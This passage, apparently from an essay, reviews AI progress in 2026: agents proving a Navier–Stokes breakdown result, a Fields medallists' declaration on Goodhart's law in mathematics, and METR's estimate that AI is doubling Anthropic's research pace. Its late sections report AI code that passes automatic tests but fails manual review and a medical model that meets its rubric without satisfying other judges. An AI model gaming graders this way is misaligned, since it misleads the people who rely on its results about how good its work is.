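AI has now proved major results in mathematics, which appears to be a difficult case for a learner that needs frequent feedback because a proof of an open problem either works or does not. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settles a question that had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, which is about 100 years of continuous work for one agent.

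A search like this can get feedback before it reaches the final result. Mathematicians divide long proofs into *lemmas*, smaller results that they can prove separately. Suppose a proof needs five lemmas, and an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving each in a single attempt. The chance of proving all five in one attempt at the whole proof is one in 10^15. But if 10,000 agents each make one independent attempt at the first lemma, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.995 per cent. They can check that proof, keep it and move on to the next lemma. With 50,000 attempts in total, they have about a 99.98 per cent chance of proving all five this way.

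This works like the combination lock with visible rooms, except that the calculation assumes the agents start with a list of the lemmas they need. A proof checker can confirm that a lemma is true but not that it is useful, and most true statements are irrelevant to the problem. Choosing promising lemmas depends on the starting model, which has learned from a large body of human mathematics and can train on problems with known answers.

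The agents also don't have to change their weights to solve the open problem, because they can use skills they already have, keep notes and share results. Solving an open problem this way refutes the idea that a pass-or-fail goal puts a problem out of reach, but it doesn't show that a model could learn mathematics from nothing with a single reward at the end.

This result is consistent with Reed's argument, because a formal proof is text that a computer can check. But the proof shows how far beyond existing human results an AI can go in a field with checkable text outputs, without needing real-world deployment.

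People disagree about whether these are the advances mathematicians want. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually turned into textbook material. The signatories fear that a rapid supply of answers will disrupt this process.

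Their complaint is an example of Goodhart's law in a field with an almost perfect automatic check. The check establishes that a theorem is true, but not that anyone understands why. When humans wrote the proofs, proof and understanding usually went together, because someone had to understand a problem to solve it. The declaration shows that counting solved problems no longer measures what mathematicians used it to measure, though it does not show that AI proofs lack new ideas.

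*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains two objections. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully absorbed, and that studying machine-made proofs could become a new route to understanding. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal but thinks the signatories should have criticised their own institutions, which have long rewarded people for how many papers they publish. In his view, the number of papers was already a faulty proxy for understanding before AI began to exploit it.

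### Faster progress on well-specified tasks

AI research is the most direct test of whether an AI can help to improve AI. METR worked for 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this estimate applies to "well-specified tasks", and the earlier rate is the one between March 2024 and October 2025.

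The main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analyses of the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

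Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this implies for researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Better models come partly from more computing power and partly from better methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. She allows for an increase of two to three times. She then assumes that the rate at which researchers find better methods depends equally on their labour and on the computing power available for experiments:

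rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments).

To double or triple the rate with the same computing power, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra suggests that the current figure may be about ten. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Cotra's figure depends heavily on the assumed formula. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and also found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

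Cotra writes that if the acceleration keeps reinforcing itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Reed would expect scores to rise just as much without producing superintelligence. Both views predict faster progress on tasks with clear answers, so METR's main estimate cannot be used to tell which is right. The estimate does count against the strongest reading of Yampolskiy's argument, because people and AI systems working together can evidently recognise enough improvements to speed up the process. But people still make many of the choices, so the system is not improving itself alone.

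*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities have improved and become harder to measure. In an earlier example described by the newsletter Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's test set, so METR could no longer put a firm upper limit on its ability, and an apparent acceleration might have been a statistical artefact. METR and Anthropic have also disagreed about when progress became fast enough to matter. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed an early-warning threshold for AI-driven research.

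### Work that is hard to check

Deciding between Reed and Cotra requires knowing whether AI is improving as fast at work that only experienced people can judge. The evidence for this is older and thinner. In a small trial, METR (2025) gave an AI agent real software tasks, and the agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Reed cites a similar finding for SWE-bench, the collection of software faults that Verma used. The software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the AI repairs that the automatic grader accepted.

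This gap is hard to close by writing better tests. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its own measurements, pointed out that developers can train models on any task that can be graded automatically. Models therefore get more practice at gradable work than at other work, and their scores on gradable work tend to overstate how useful they are elsewhere.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared tidy tasks with "messy" ones, which had features of real work such as missing information or a changing environment. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, no model in the study succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half of the longer tasks. Those models are now far out of date, so the trend matters more than their success rates. The study found that success on messy tasks was lower but rose at a similar rate. If that pattern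 has continued, poor feedback delays progress in such work but does not stop it. However, even the messy tasks were scored automatically, so the study did not test work that depends on human judgement.

Gupta and Joshi describe a medical model that got better at meeting its rubric but not at satisfying other judges, an example of the failure Reed predicts. That result came from one training method and one set of rubrics, and a hospital that recorded its patients' outcomes could provide better feedback. Collecting those records would require the kind of real-world use that Reed thinks AI needs.
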